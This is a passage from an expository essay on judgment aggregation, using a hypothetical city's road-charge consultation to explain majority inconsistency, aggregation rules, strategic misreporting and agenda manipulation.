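| Accept both | Only *p* | Only *q* | Neither | Inconsistent, 3 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 71% | 99.99% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 58% | 78% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 42% | 22% |
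| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 16% | 0.01% |

In the top row, support for each premise is exactly even, so each gets a majority half the time, both do a quarter of the time, and *r* hardly ever does. In every other row, a group of a million would be almost certain to be consistent or almost certain to be inconsistent. The rows with 49% and 51% end up at opposite extremes, even though their publics are almost the same. A larger public therefore only makes the outcome implied by the underlying shares more certain.

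This seems to conflict with Dietrich and List's theorem that inconsistency disappears as a group grows. Besides independence, the theorem requires everyone to be equally competent and more likely right than wrong on every issue, whatever the truth is.

The two results are consistent because the hopeful theorem requires citizens to be competent on every issue, including the conclusion. Suppose that congestion is serious and a charge would reduce it, so by the agreed rule the city should introduce one. Each citizen has a 60% chance of being right about *p* and, independently, a 60% chance of being right about *q*. She accepts *r* only if she is right about both, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The citizens are competent on each premise but not on the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In a group of a million, majorities will almost certainly accept *p* and *q* but reject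 *r*.

List proved the general version. If both premises are true and each person's chance of judging each one correctly is between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half), inconsistency becomes almost certain as the group grows. Above 71%, it disappears as the group grows. This threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 93% for ten. If at least one premise is false, any chance above 50% is enough to avoid inconsistency in a large group, because the majority rejects both that premise and the conclusion. These results assume that being right about one premise doesn't make a person more likely to be right about the other. If the same people tend to be right about both, inconsistency is less likely, and if everyone is either right about both or wrong about both, it can't occur.

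Dietrich and List show that people needn't be equally competent, and they also prove a theorem with a weaker assumption, that people only tend to be competent. The available evidence may then mislead most people in some situations, as long as these are no more likely than equally favourable ones. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability stops short of certainty, so size no longer guarantees consistency.

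Researchers have found few convincing cases of majority cycles among candidates or policies, but that doesn't make contradictions between majority judgments unlikely. List shows that if voters have even a slight tendency to favour the correct option, cycles vanish as the electorate grows. But a similarly slight tendency to judge true premises correctly makes the *p*, *q*, *r* contradiction nearly certain. He cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California, where voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. Nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three, so there was no contradiction, and List calls the evidence anecdotal. Still, the result shows that a sentence such as "Californians wanted this package" can badly misdescribe a set of majorities.

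### Settling for nearly consistent

A city might be content with a summarizer that contradicts itself only once in ten thousand consultations. The theorems discussed so far don't rule out such a summarizer, because each proof needs only one pattern of views on which the method fails.

Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, studied rules that may fail consistency on a small fraction of all possible patterns, and independence on a small fraction too. He found that this leeway makes very little possible for two premises and a conclusion that requires both. Such a rule must either reject one of the premises nearly always or be close to an oligarchy, in which the public accepts a proposition if and only if every member of a fixed group does.

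The result is weak for large publics because the failure rate it requires shrinks as the group grows. Nehama can conclude that a rule agrees with an oligarchy on at least 90% of patterns, or accepts one of the premises on less than 10% of them, only if the failure rate is below some constant times 0.1⁴/*n*², where *n* is the number of people. For a million people, that limit is the constant times 10⁻¹⁶, so a summarizer that fails on one pattern in ten thousand fails far too often for the theorem to apply.

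*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on group size. It considers rules that decide each proposition separately and in the same way, and proves that any such rule that is consistent on a large enough fraction of patterns must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer. The required fraction depends only on how close the match must be, so it is the same for three people and for three million. The theorem shows that such a fraction exists but doesn't give its value.

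An oligarchy accepts a proposition only when all its members do, so it must be small to accept many propositions. If each member of a group of ten accepts or rejects a premise by tossing a coin, all ten accept it only once in 1,024 times on average. A rule that accepts propositions about half the time must therefore be close to a dictatorship. The theorem of Filmus and colleagues can also apply to a summarizer that only roughly decides each proposition separately. If the summarizer agrees with a strictly separate rule on 99% of patterns and is consistent on 99%, the separate rule is consistent on at least 98%. If that is enough for the theorem, the summarizer is also close to an oligarchy or a constant answer.

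Both papers measure failure as if every citizen tossed a fair coin on each premise. This is the case in the top row of the table above, where majority voting gives inconsistent results about a quarter of the time. Nehama calls the assumption "certainly unrealistic". Real opinion covers only a small part of what is logically possible, so a summarizer could do badly on coin-tossing citizens and still be consistent on nearly every real consultation, or the reverse. We therefore need to know whether real opinions have a structure that keeps majorities consistent.

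### When citizens can be lined up

One such structure is unidimensional alignment. *A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions* (List 2003) shows that it is enough to avoid the impossibility. People are unidimensionally aligned if they can line up from left to right so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it.

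The constructed city can't form such a line. The 300,000 citizens who accept everything are the only ones who accept *r*, so they must stand at one end. The 360,000 who accept only *p* must stand directly beside them, since otherwise the supporters of *p* would be split up. For the same reason, the 340,000 who accept only *q* must stand directly beside them too, and there isn't room for both. Now suppose instead that those 340,000 reject all three propositions:

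| Place in the line | Citizens | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 300,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Middle | 360,000 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Right | 340,000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The majorities accept *p*, reject *q* and reject *r*, which is consistent. These are also the judgments of the people in the middle of the line, and that is no accident. Any block that starts at one end and contains more than half of the people must include the middle person, so she is on the winning side of every vote, and her own judgments are consistent. (List and Pettit, who illustrate this with five people, state the theorem for odd numbers, so that there is always one middle person.)

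The same idea can be used to keep medians of numerical estimates consistent. In Dietrich and List's example, lining up three experts so that their productivity estimates fall also makes their employment estimates rise. But their GDP estimates fall and then rise, from 2,900 to 2,756 to 3,393 billion euros, and the medians are inconsistent.

If anyone accepts *r*, alignment on the road charge requires either that nobody accepts only *p* or that nobody accepts only *q*. A million people will never meet this condition exactly, but they may not need to. If just 1% of citizens accept only *q*, the majorities can be inconsistent only when support for *r* is between 49% and 50%. Inconsistency becomes a real risk when a proposal has two large groups of opponents, each of which accepts a different half of the case for it.

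Some theorists have hoped that discussion would bring people closer to a common line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) is the main test, though it concerns rankings of options rather than judgments on linked propositions. The matching structure for rankings is single-peakedness. Here the options stand in a line, and each person likes options less as they get further from her favourite in either direction. The 100 residents who ranked a road charge, more buses and no change fit this pattern if buses stand in the middle. Someone who ranks no change first, the charge second and buses last doesn't fit that line. When everyone fits the same line, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

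The data come from nine deliberative polls, covering thirteen issues with between 132 and 343 participants each. In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share who fitted it, before and after the deliberation.

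On average that share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, and by 12 points on three with somewhat more. On the three prominent issues, which included the Australian head of state and the British monarchy, it fell by 0.6 points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. An experiment within that poll suggests that the discussion caused the rise. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half discussed it second, and in both groups most or all of the rise came in the period when they discussed it.

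On the ten issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who ended up better informed and by 5 among the rest. By the researchers' measure, agreement about which option was best increased on only four of the thirteen issues, so many participants instead gained a shared picture of what they disagreed about. But according to Poli Sci Data's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, Rafiee Rad and Roy found in 2021 that deliberation doesn't always improve group preferences.

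Placing the options on a common line also doesn't guarantee consistent reasons. The constructed city has only two options, to charge or not to charge, so every ranking is single-peaked, but the contradiction still arises. A consultation that only collects written comments also does not bring people together for a weekend. Its input is more like the polls' first interviews, where the best line fitted only about half of the participants on the less prominent issues.

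## Which condition can be given up, and what does each choice cost?

If citizens' views don't happen to line up, a city can still get a consistent report, but only by giving up something else. List and Pettit sort the options by the condition that each one relaxes:

- Universal domain: the group talks until its members' views are close enough for majority voting to work.
- Anonymity: one person or a small body has the authority to decide.
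- Systematicity: the group votes on some propositions and derives the others from the results.
- Completeness: the group takes a position only where support is especially strong.
- Consistency or deductive closure: the group lives with a contradiction, or refuses to accept what follows from its own judgments.

They find nothing attractive in the last option, since such judgments could hardly guide action.

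In the constructed city, 300,000 citizens accept all three propositions, 360,000 accept only *p* (congestion is serious), and 340,000 accept only *q* (a charge would reduce it). The table shows the public's view under each of seven rules. A dash means the public takes no position.

| Rule | *p* | *q* | *r* | Main condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each proposition | Accept | Accept | Reject | Consistency |
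| Premise-based | Accept | Accept | Accept | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | – | – | Reject | Systematicity and completeness |
| Distance-based | Accept | Reject | Reject | Systematicity |
| Quota above two thirds | – | – | Reject | Completeness |
| Unanimity | – | – | – | Completeness |
| One fixed citizen, who accepts only *q* | Reject | Accept | Reject | Anonymity |

List, in *Collective Wisdom*, makes a similar comparison for the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which debated whether the legislature should have one chamber or two. The Assembly had three groups of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted to stabilize the regime and thought two chambers would do it. The radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would have the opposite effect. The reactionaries expected two chambers to bring stability and opposed them for that reason. A majority therefore accepted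 each premise for a second chamber, but the Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected it.

### Letting the premises decide

Under the premise-based rule, the city takes separate majority votes on *p* and *q*, then uses the agreed link to decide *r*, ignoring the citizens' own answers on *r*. Both premises pass, so the city introduces a charge that 70% of its citizens oppose. A report written this way might read, "Residents think congestion is serious, believe a charge would reduce it, and therefore support one."

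Pettit defends voting on the premises and letting the results determine the conclusion. A state can tax and punish people, he argues, so they need protection against arbitrary decisions. They must therefore be able to ask for the reasons behind a decision and dispute whether those reasons are sound and whether they support it. A group that votes on its premises has reasons that people can hold it to. If it votes only on the conclusion, the outcome depends partly on how far the majorities for the different premises overlap, which isn't a reason anyone could dispute.

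One could answer that each citizen still has reasons, as each judge on a court does. Pettit replies that a group often has too many members for anyone to question them individually. A good summary would weaken this reply, because it could describe the two groups of opponents and leave a supporter of the charge with two arguments to answer instead of 700,000.

Kornhauser and Sager's example of a retrial is harder for Pettit. A court must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Under the premise-based rule, the court denies the retrial because only one judge accepts each ground, even though two of the three judges think the appellant should have it. Pettit agrees that this seems wrong and suggests that the court could revise one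 of the votes on the grounds, treat both grounds as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if every judge rejects it. Any of these can lead the court to grant the retrial, but a court that picks one after seeing the votes is choosing its method by the result it gives.

Pettit also concedes that a body as large as an electorate will rarely agree on which considerations should settle an issue. His argument therefore applies better to a council that has to justify its decision than to the million people who wrote to it.

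Another argument for voting on the premises is that it leads to more accurate decisions. In the case discussed earlier, both premises are true and each citizen has a 60% chance of being right about each. With a million citizens, the premise-based rule almost certainly gets *r* right, while the conclusion-based rule almost certainly gets it wrong. If either premise is false, both rules almost certainly make the correct decision to reject the charge. List concludes that voting on the conclusion is good at avoiding unjustified measures but usually bad at finding justified ones.

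*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* reaches a different result for large groups. It treats voting as a game between people with a common interest, whereas List assumes that citizens simply report what they believe. Voting on premises still pools information better than voting on the outcome in a group of any size, but the gain is generally marginal when many people have independent opinions. Both arguments apply only to premises that are true or false. "Congestion is serious" is partly a judgment about how much delay people should put up with, and List raises the same difficulty about the French premise that stability was desirable.

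### Deciding only the conclusion

The conclusion-based rule is simpler. The city counts answers to *r* and reports that residents oppose the charge. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, connect this rule with a minimal liberal view of politics, in which people need to agree on what to do but may keep their reasons private.

The drawback is that the council learns nothing it could use to improve the plan. It doesn't find out that the opponents have two different objections. If it considers a bus lane next year, it will have no collective view on congestion to start from.

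### Finding the closest consistent view

A distance-based rule looks for the consistent judgment set that is closest to what everyone thinks. Baumeister, Rothe and Selker (2017), in *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, describe the best-known version, the Kemeny rule. For each consistent set, one counts the propositions on which it differs from each citizen's judgments and adds up the differences. The set with the smallest total wins, which is the same as having the most agreements:

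| Possible public view | Agree on *p* | Agree on *q* | Agree on *r* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept *p*, *q* and *r* | 660,000 | 640,000 | 300,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Accept only *p* | 660,000 | 360,000 | 700,000 | 1,720,000 |
| Accept only *q* | 340,000 | 640,000 | 700,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Accept none | 340,000 | 360,000 | 700,000 | 1,400,000 |

The three majority judgments together would score 2,000,000 agreements, but they contradict one another, so at least one must be reversed. Reversing *q* loses 280,000 agreements, reversing *p* loses 320,000 and reversing the judgment on *r* loses 400,000. The rule therefore reverses *q*, which has the narrowest majority. Under this rule, the public accepts *p* and rejects both *q* and *r*, although 64% of citizens accept *q*.

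This rule uses everyone's answers to every question, and it returns the majority judgments whenever they are consistent. But in a report based on it, the council would read that residents don't believe a charge would reduce congestion, when most of them do. A small shift in opinion can also change the result. If 10,001 of the citizens who accept only *p* came to accept only *q* instead, the majority for *p* would become the narrower one. The collective judgment would then be that congestion isn't serious but that a charge would reduce it. About 1% of the citizens would have reversed the collective judgments on both premises, without anyone changing their mind about the charge itself.

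Small groups often produce ties. Baumeister and colleagues find that when three judges each hold a different one of the city's three views, all three judgment sets are equally close to the group, so the court needs another way to choose.

### Asking for more than a majority

Suppose the public accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of citizens do. The 66% who accept *p* and the 64% who accept *q* are too few, but the 70% who reject *r* are enough. The public therefore rejects the charge and takes no position on either premise.

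A quota above two thirds can never produce a contradiction on this agenda. Suppose more than two thirds of citizens accepted *p*, more than two thirds accepted *q*, and more than two thirds rejected *r*. Fewer than a third would disagree with each judgment, so the dissenters would make up less than the whole city even if no citizen disagreed with more than one. At least one citizen would therefore accept *p*, accept *q* and reject *r*, which is impossible because every citizen is consistent. The only other possible contradictions involve two incompatible judgments, such as accepting *r* while rejecting *p*. If each had more than two thirds support, some citizen would again have to hold both.

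Dietrich and List give the exact threshold for any agenda. Let *n* be the number of people and *z* the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is contradictory but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. A rule that requires *m* votes for each proposition guarantees consistency if and only if *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*. For the city, *z* is 3, so *m* must be at least 666,667.

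More complicated reasoning needs a higher threshold. If citizens may also dispute the rule that links the premises to the conclusion, *z* rises to 4 and the city needs more than 750,000 votes to accept a proposition. The 70% against the charge are then too few, and the public accepts only the linking rule. With ten premises and an undisputed linking rule, the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91%.

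A quota rule can also accept premises without accepting the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose that 36% of citizens accept everything, 32% accept only *p* and 32% accept only *q*. Each premise has 68% support and passes, but neither *r* nor its negation does. The report would state that congestion is serious and that a charge would reduce it, but leave open whether to adopt the charge. A reader could naturally infer that the public supports the charge, when 64% oppose it.

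List and Pettit show that the group can add the logical consequences of its judgments and stay consistent, but only if it gives up systematicity as well. List explains that if the group keeps both systematicity and deductive closure, the only rules that respect unanimity are oligarchies. An oligarchy that treats everyone alike must include everyone, so the public could accept only what all million citizens accept.

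List observes that bodies with strict consensus requirements, such as the UN Security Council, often have to suspend judgment. That probably matters less for a consultation report than for a council that has to act. An official can write that no position on *p* or *q* had two-thirds support, and give the percentages.

### Giving someone authority, or hoping for agreement

List and Pettit describe a milder form of authority than letting one citizen's views stand for everyone's, which few cities would accept. Someone decides only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. An analyst who resolves a contradiction in a draft summary by rewriting one of the sentences uses much the same power, but citizens usually can't appeal.

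Questions can also be assigned by expertise. In what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure, different people judge different premises. The residents might vote on whether congestion is serious, and traffic engineers on whether a charge would reduce it. This could well improve the answer on *q*, but the 360,000 residents who think a charge wouldn't work would lose their say on that question.

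Relaxing universal domain avoids all of these drawbacks if citizens' views fall into a helpful pattern, such as unidimensional alignment. The city can encourage discussion, but it can't count on discussion to produce such a pattern. Christian List doubts that a body with conflicts as deep as those of 1789 would reach the necessary agreement.

### Which rule people prefer

If theory doesn't settle the choice, the city might ask its citizens which rule they want. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, put a similar question to 1,092 people. They read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a post for someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee young and four thought her trilingual, but only two thought her both. Participants said whether they preferred a separate vote on each criterion,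 which would give her the post, or a single vote on whether she met both, which would not.

When nobody wanted the post, 35% of participants preferred separate votes, compared with 50% when it was highly sought after. In versions where the two criteria seldom go together (being young and having long experience of managing teams), the shares were 42% and 52%. People therefore leaned towards the procedure that was more favourable to the employee. Simplicity mattered much more, as participants' ratings of which procedure was simpler explained about 16% of the variation in their preferences, against 1.5% for whether the post was desirable. On average, they found the single vote simpler.

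Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed the same people two versions of one problem. In the first, four of seven experts rated an employee competent and four rated him motivated, but only two thought he was both. The second had the same vote counts but used "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. Of 260 participants, 61% followed the majority votes on each trait when that meant judging the employee competent and motivated, but only 45% did when it meant judging him incompetent and unmotivated. In a second experiment, with 244 people and "or" in place of "and", 57% followed the vote on the whole statement when it favoured the employee and 44% when it didn't.

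Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the result, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely. Judging an employee is also very different from judging a city's transport policy. Still, if changing a few words can change which rule most people follow, a public vote on the rule might mainly reflect how the city described the options. In 2011, the review *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* found very little data on how lay people resolve such cases.

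People on the losing side may find a result easier to accept when the group has worked through the reasons. Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Kameda in which participants whose view lost agreed more with the final judgment if their group had discussed the separate elements first.

### When honesty doesn't pay

So far, every citizen has answered honestly, but the premise-based rule can reward dishonest answers. If the city announces that it will use this rule, a citizen who thinks congestion is serious but a charge would be useless has a problem. She opposes the charge, yet her honest answer on *p* helps to bring it about. If she cares only about whether the charge is adopted, she does better to deny both premises. List points out that the French Assembly would have had the same problem if it had voted on premises. The reactionaries could have denied that two chambers would bring stability,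 and the radicals could have denied that stability was desirable.

Dietrich and List call people who care only about the conclusion outcome-oriented. For an outcome-oriented opponent of the charge, rejecting both premises never leads to a worse result than voting honestly and sometimes leads to a better one. If all 700,000 opponents do this, each premise gets only 300,000 votes and the charge fails, just as it would under the conclusion-based rule. Dietrich and List prove in general that the two rules lead to the same decision when people are outcome-oriented and vote in their own best interest. However, the city's records would wrongly show 70% of residents denying that congestion is serious, when 66% believe that it is.

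Reason-oriented people, who care about the group's judgments on the premises and not about the conclusion, have no motive to misreport their own judgments under the premise-based rule. Dietrich and List regard it as an empirical question whether people are like this. They note that advocates of deliberative democracy tend to expect reason-oriented people, while economists tend to expect people who care about the conclusion.

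Their 2007 paper also identifies every rule that gives people no opportunity to gain in this way. Among rules that accept all combinations of consistent and complete views, these are exactly the ones that satisfy independence and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. These conditions are enough because, under independence, a citizen can't change the result on *r* by lying about *p* or *q*. She could only lie about *r* itself, and under monotonicity that can't help her.

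Independence is also necessary. If a rule lacks it, there are two patterns of answers in which each citizen's answer on *r* is the same but the public's judgment on *r* differs. If we turn the first pattern into the second by replacing one citizen's answers at a time, the public's judgment on *r* must flip at some step. The citizen whose answers changed at that step has the same view on *r* before and after, so the public disagrees with her in one of the two cases. In that case, she can get her way on *r* by giving the other set of answers.

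In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the necessary part of this result to questions with numerical answers. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that around 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A visitor who had guessed above the median couldn't have raised it by guessing higher, but could have raised the average.

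Their third theorem follows from this result and their impossibility theorem. No rule that is safe from misreporting can satisfy universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality together when three or more questions are connected.

The distance-based rule breaks independence and is therefore open to misreporting. The premise-based rule is safe from misreporting on the premises but not on the conclusion. The conclusion-based rule and the two-thirds quota are safe from misreporting on everything they cover, but only because they leave questions unanswered. A city that wants a full set of reasons and conclusions from its citizens therefore has to accept some risk that people will misreport their views.

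The size of that risk depends on how many people would have to answer falsely to change the outcome. In the constructed city, no single person can change it. Defeating the charge under the premise-based rule would take false answers on *q* from at least 140,000 of the 340,000 citizens who accept only *q*, which would require an organized campaign. Dietrich and List add that people also need to know how others are answering. A consultation that publishes running totals gives a campaign that information.

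## How can the choice and order of propositions reverse the result?

Someone who picks the questions with a result in mind can change the result without anyone giving a false answer. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose three board members vote on statements about the economy. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members don't believe it. He therefore replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two propositions, "GDP will grow" and "if GDP grows, prices will rise".

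| | GDP will grow | If GDP grows, prices will rise | Prices will rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Second member | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Third member | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The board accepts each of the two new propositions by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise. The board would have rejected that conclusion by the same margin in a direct vote. All the members answer honestly. The chair may sincerely expect inflation, or he may just want the higher interest rates that would follow if the board predicted it.

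Officials in the constructed city could do the same. Of its million citizens, 66% accept *p* (congestion is serious), 64% accept *q* (a road charge would reduce it) and 70% reject *r* (the city should introduce the charge). Everyone agrees that *r* holds exactly when *p* and *q* both hold, so an official who asks only about *p* and *q* can report that the residents' answers justify a charge. If the questionnaire contains only *r*, the official has to report that residents oppose one. Each questionnaire produces consistent majorities, so an editor checking either report for contradictions will find none.

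### One problem, several descriptions

Dietrich defines the scope of an agenda as all the propositions that any complete and consistent set of answers would settle. Answers on *p* and *q* always settle *r*, so *r* is within the scope of a questionnaire that omits it. An answer on *r* doesn't always settle *p* and *q*, because someone who rejects *r* might reject *p*, *q* or both. Two agendas are equivalent if they have the same scope, so asking about *p* and *q* is equivalent to asking about all three propositions.

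Equivalent agendas can look different. In 1991, the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin, and whether the government should move too. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, imagine a committee of three making this decision. One member would move both institutions, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. Under the premise-based rule, the group votes on the premises and derives the rest. If the premises are whether to move each institution, the committee sends both to Berlin.

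But the German parliament also considered a motion that the parliament and government should not be in different cities. Suppose the committee votes on whether to move the parliament and whether to keep the two together. Moving the parliament still wins by two to one, but only the member who would move both wants them together, so the parliament goes to Berlin and the government stays in Bonn. Nobody has changed their mind, and as long as each institution must be in one of the two cities, the answers to either pair of questions determine the answers to the other pair.

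The same trick works in the constructed city, though less naturally. Let *s* be the proposition that *p* and *q* are either both true or both false. Only the 300,000 citizens who accept both *p* and *q* accept *s*, so 70% reject it. If the city votes on *p* and *s*, it concludes that congestion is serious but a charge wouldn't reduce it. If it votes on *q* and *s*, it concludes that a charge would work but congestion isn't serious. If it votes on *p* and *q*, it concludes that it should introduce the charge.

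In the road charge case, "congestion is serious" seems to be a more basic statement than *s*, so the city should vote on that. But Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think that every decision has one primary formulation, and in the German case both pairs of questions sound equally sensible. A group might agree on a formulation before it votes. If it can't, they argue, it should want a rule that gives the same result under every equivalent formulation. They find that such rules exist but generally can't treat all members alike, unless the group may leave some questions undecided.

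### What would make the agenda harmless

Dietrich asks which rules would protect a group from an agenda setter who can choose among several agendas. He distinguishes three kinds of protection:

- Basic agenda-insensitivity: if a proposition is on two possible agendas, the group reaches the same judgment on it under both.
- Full agenda-insensitivity: this also holds for propositions that are only within the scope of the two agendas.
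- Focal agenda-insensitivity: the group's judgments, stated or implied, don't depend on the agenda where everyone agrees.

The distance-based rule, which picks the consistent view closest to everyone's answers, lacks even the basic kind. It accepts both *p* and *q* if the city asks only about those two, but rejects *q* if the city also asks about *r*. An official who wants to report that residents doubt the charge would work can get that result by adding a question about something else. Quota rules have a different weakness. Putting the linking rule on the agenda raises the quota that every other proposition must meet.

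Basic agenda-insensitivity requires independence, because otherwise an agenda setter could change the judgment on one proposition by adding or removing others. It also requires the results on larger and smaller agendas to match on the propositions they share. The central-bank chair's two agendas share no propositions, so the basic condition can't be applied to them directly. But it still rules out his manipulation if the board could also have voted on all three propositions at once, because no consistent result of that vote could match the results on both smaller agendas.

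If a rule adopts any full judgment set that everyone shares, focal agenda-insensitivity also requires it to satisfy what Dietrich calls implicit consensus preservation, which means that whatever follows from each person's judgments must also follow from the group's. He proves that a rule meets this condition exactly when the group's judgment set is always one that at least one member holds.

The condition is stronger than it sounds. In the constructed city, every citizen accepts *p* or *q* or both, so the public must accept at least one. Under the unanimity rule described earlier, the public accepts a proposition only if all million citizens do, and otherwise accepts its negation. Here that rule rejects both *p* and *q*, which breaks the condition. The condition also requires the public to rank buses second if every resident does, although a points system can put them first when residents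 disagree about what is best.

It is debatable whether the public should have to respect a consensus of this kind. Some citizens accept "*p* or *q*" because they think traffic is bad, and others because they think a charge would work, so it's hard to call this a shared view. Cariani and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that people can unanimously support an artificial "or" statement without giving the group any reason to adopt it. Dietrich himself calls the condition demanding, but he defends it partly because, unlike the ordinary unanimity principle, it protects the same propositions under every equivalent description of a problem.

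His main theorem is that, on almost all agendas, only dictatorships satisfy both independence and implicit consensus preservation. As usual, the rule must accept every combination of consistent views and always give a complete and consistent result. For the road charge, the proof is short and again uses winning coalitions, the groups whose support alone makes the public accept a proposition.

1. Suppose a group accepts *p*, *q* and *r*, and everyone else rejects all three. The public must adopt one of these two judgment sets. So a winning coalition for one of the propositions is a winning coalition for them all.
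2. Suppose a group accepts only *p* and everyone else accepts only *q*. The public must again adopt one of the two sets. So for any group, either it or the rest of the city is a winning coalition, but not both.

The rest of the argument is the same as in the earlier proof. Taking overlaps of winning coalitions eventually leaves a single citizen, who is the dictator.

His theorem covers far more agendas than the earlier one, which didn't apply to the road charge when everyone took the linking rule for granted. The table shows where each kind of protection leaves only dictatorships, assuming the aggregation rule adopts any judgment set that everyone shares.

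| Protection | Agendas that leave only dictatorships |
|---|---|
| Basic | Those with dense logical connections, such as rankings of three or more options |
| Full | All agendas with at least two questions |
| Focal | None |
| Basic and focal together | Almost all agendas with at least three questions |

A city could get focal protection by publishing the most common judgment set, here that of the 360,000 citizens who accept only *p*. This rule treats everyone alike and never overrides a consensus. But under it, the public rejects *q* if the city asks about all three propositions and accepts *q* if it asks about *q* alone.

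The main theorem applies to every agenda except those with at most two questions and those whose propositions are nested, so that each implies the next. For example, "the charge should be at least €10" implies "at least €5", which implies "at least €2". With nested propositions, the majority judgments are always those of the citizen in the middle. If most residents want at least €5 but not €10, adding a question about €7 can't change either judgment.

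The choice of propositions could still change what residents think. Dietrich assumes that everyone has a fixed opinion on every proposition, whether or not it is on the agenda, and notes that an agenda setter has further opportunities to influence the result if people don't. For example, a resident who sees amounts up to €50 on a form may well decide that €10 is modest.

### When earlier decisions bind later ones

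A group that agrees on which propositions to consider may still have to decide them in some order. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies groups that decide one proposition at a time. If the propositions a group has already accepted settle the next one, the group accepts what follows from them, whatever its members think about the new proposition. Otherwise, it follows the members' votes.

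List calls this rule "priority to the past". It suits courts that follow precedent, governments that would lose credibility by breaking a commitment, and any group that would lose a lot by reversing a decision. A group could instead give priority to the present and revise what it accepted earlier, but his results concern groups that give priority to the past.

Three orders give three different results in the constructed city.

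| Order | Decided by majority | Forced by earlier decisions | The public's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *r* | Accept *p*, accept *q* | Accept *r*, which 70% reject | The city should introduce the charge |
| *r*, *p*, *q* | Reject *r*, accept *p* | Reject *q*, which 64% accept | Congestion is serious, but a charge wouldn't reduce it |
| *r*, *q*, *p* | Reject *r*, accept *q* | Reject *p*, which 66% accept | A charge would reduce congestion, but it isn't serious |

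In the *r*, *p*, *q* order, for example, the city first rejects the charge. It next accepts that congestion is serious, which is compatible with rejecting the charge. But it can't accept that a charge would work, because the charge would then be justified. The other three possible orders produce no new results, since only the last proposition is ever overruled.

An agenda setter can therefore choose among three results, but no order leads the public to reject all three propositions. *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) shows that some order reaches a consistent view exactly when no other consistent view agrees with the majority on all the same propositions and at least one more. Rejecting all three fails this condition because it agrees with the majority only on *r*, while accepting only *p* agrees with it on both *r* and *p*.

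Order can reverse a judgment exactly when the combined votes are inconsistent. List proves this for any agent, including a single person. In one of his examples, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces youth crime, and that reducing youth crime would justify it. He can reach either conclusion about national service without making a logical mistake, depending on which beliefs he starts from. A person can avoid this by making his beliefs consistent beforehand, but a group of consistent people may have no such remedy, because the inconsistency arises only when the group combines their votes.

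List therefore derives an impossibility theorem for order as well. If a group counts votes the same way on every proposition, treats all members alike and allows every combination of consistent views, it can't guarantee both a decision on every proposition and a result that doesn't depend on the order. The group can guarantee both if people line up from left to right in the way described earlier. It can also do so for some agendas, whatever people think. Nehring and colleagues report that order never matters if and only if every logical link joins only two propositions, as in the nested questions about the size of the charge.

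Requiring more than a majority removes only part of the problem. In the earlier example of a two-thirds quota, each premise has 68% support but only 36% of citizens accept *r*. If *r* comes last, *p* and *q* have already passed, so the city must introduce a charge that 64% oppose. If *r* comes first, neither *r* nor its negation meets the quota, so the city leaves the question open. No order leads to the opposite decision on *r*, but the order determines whether the city makes a decision.

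### Overruling everyone

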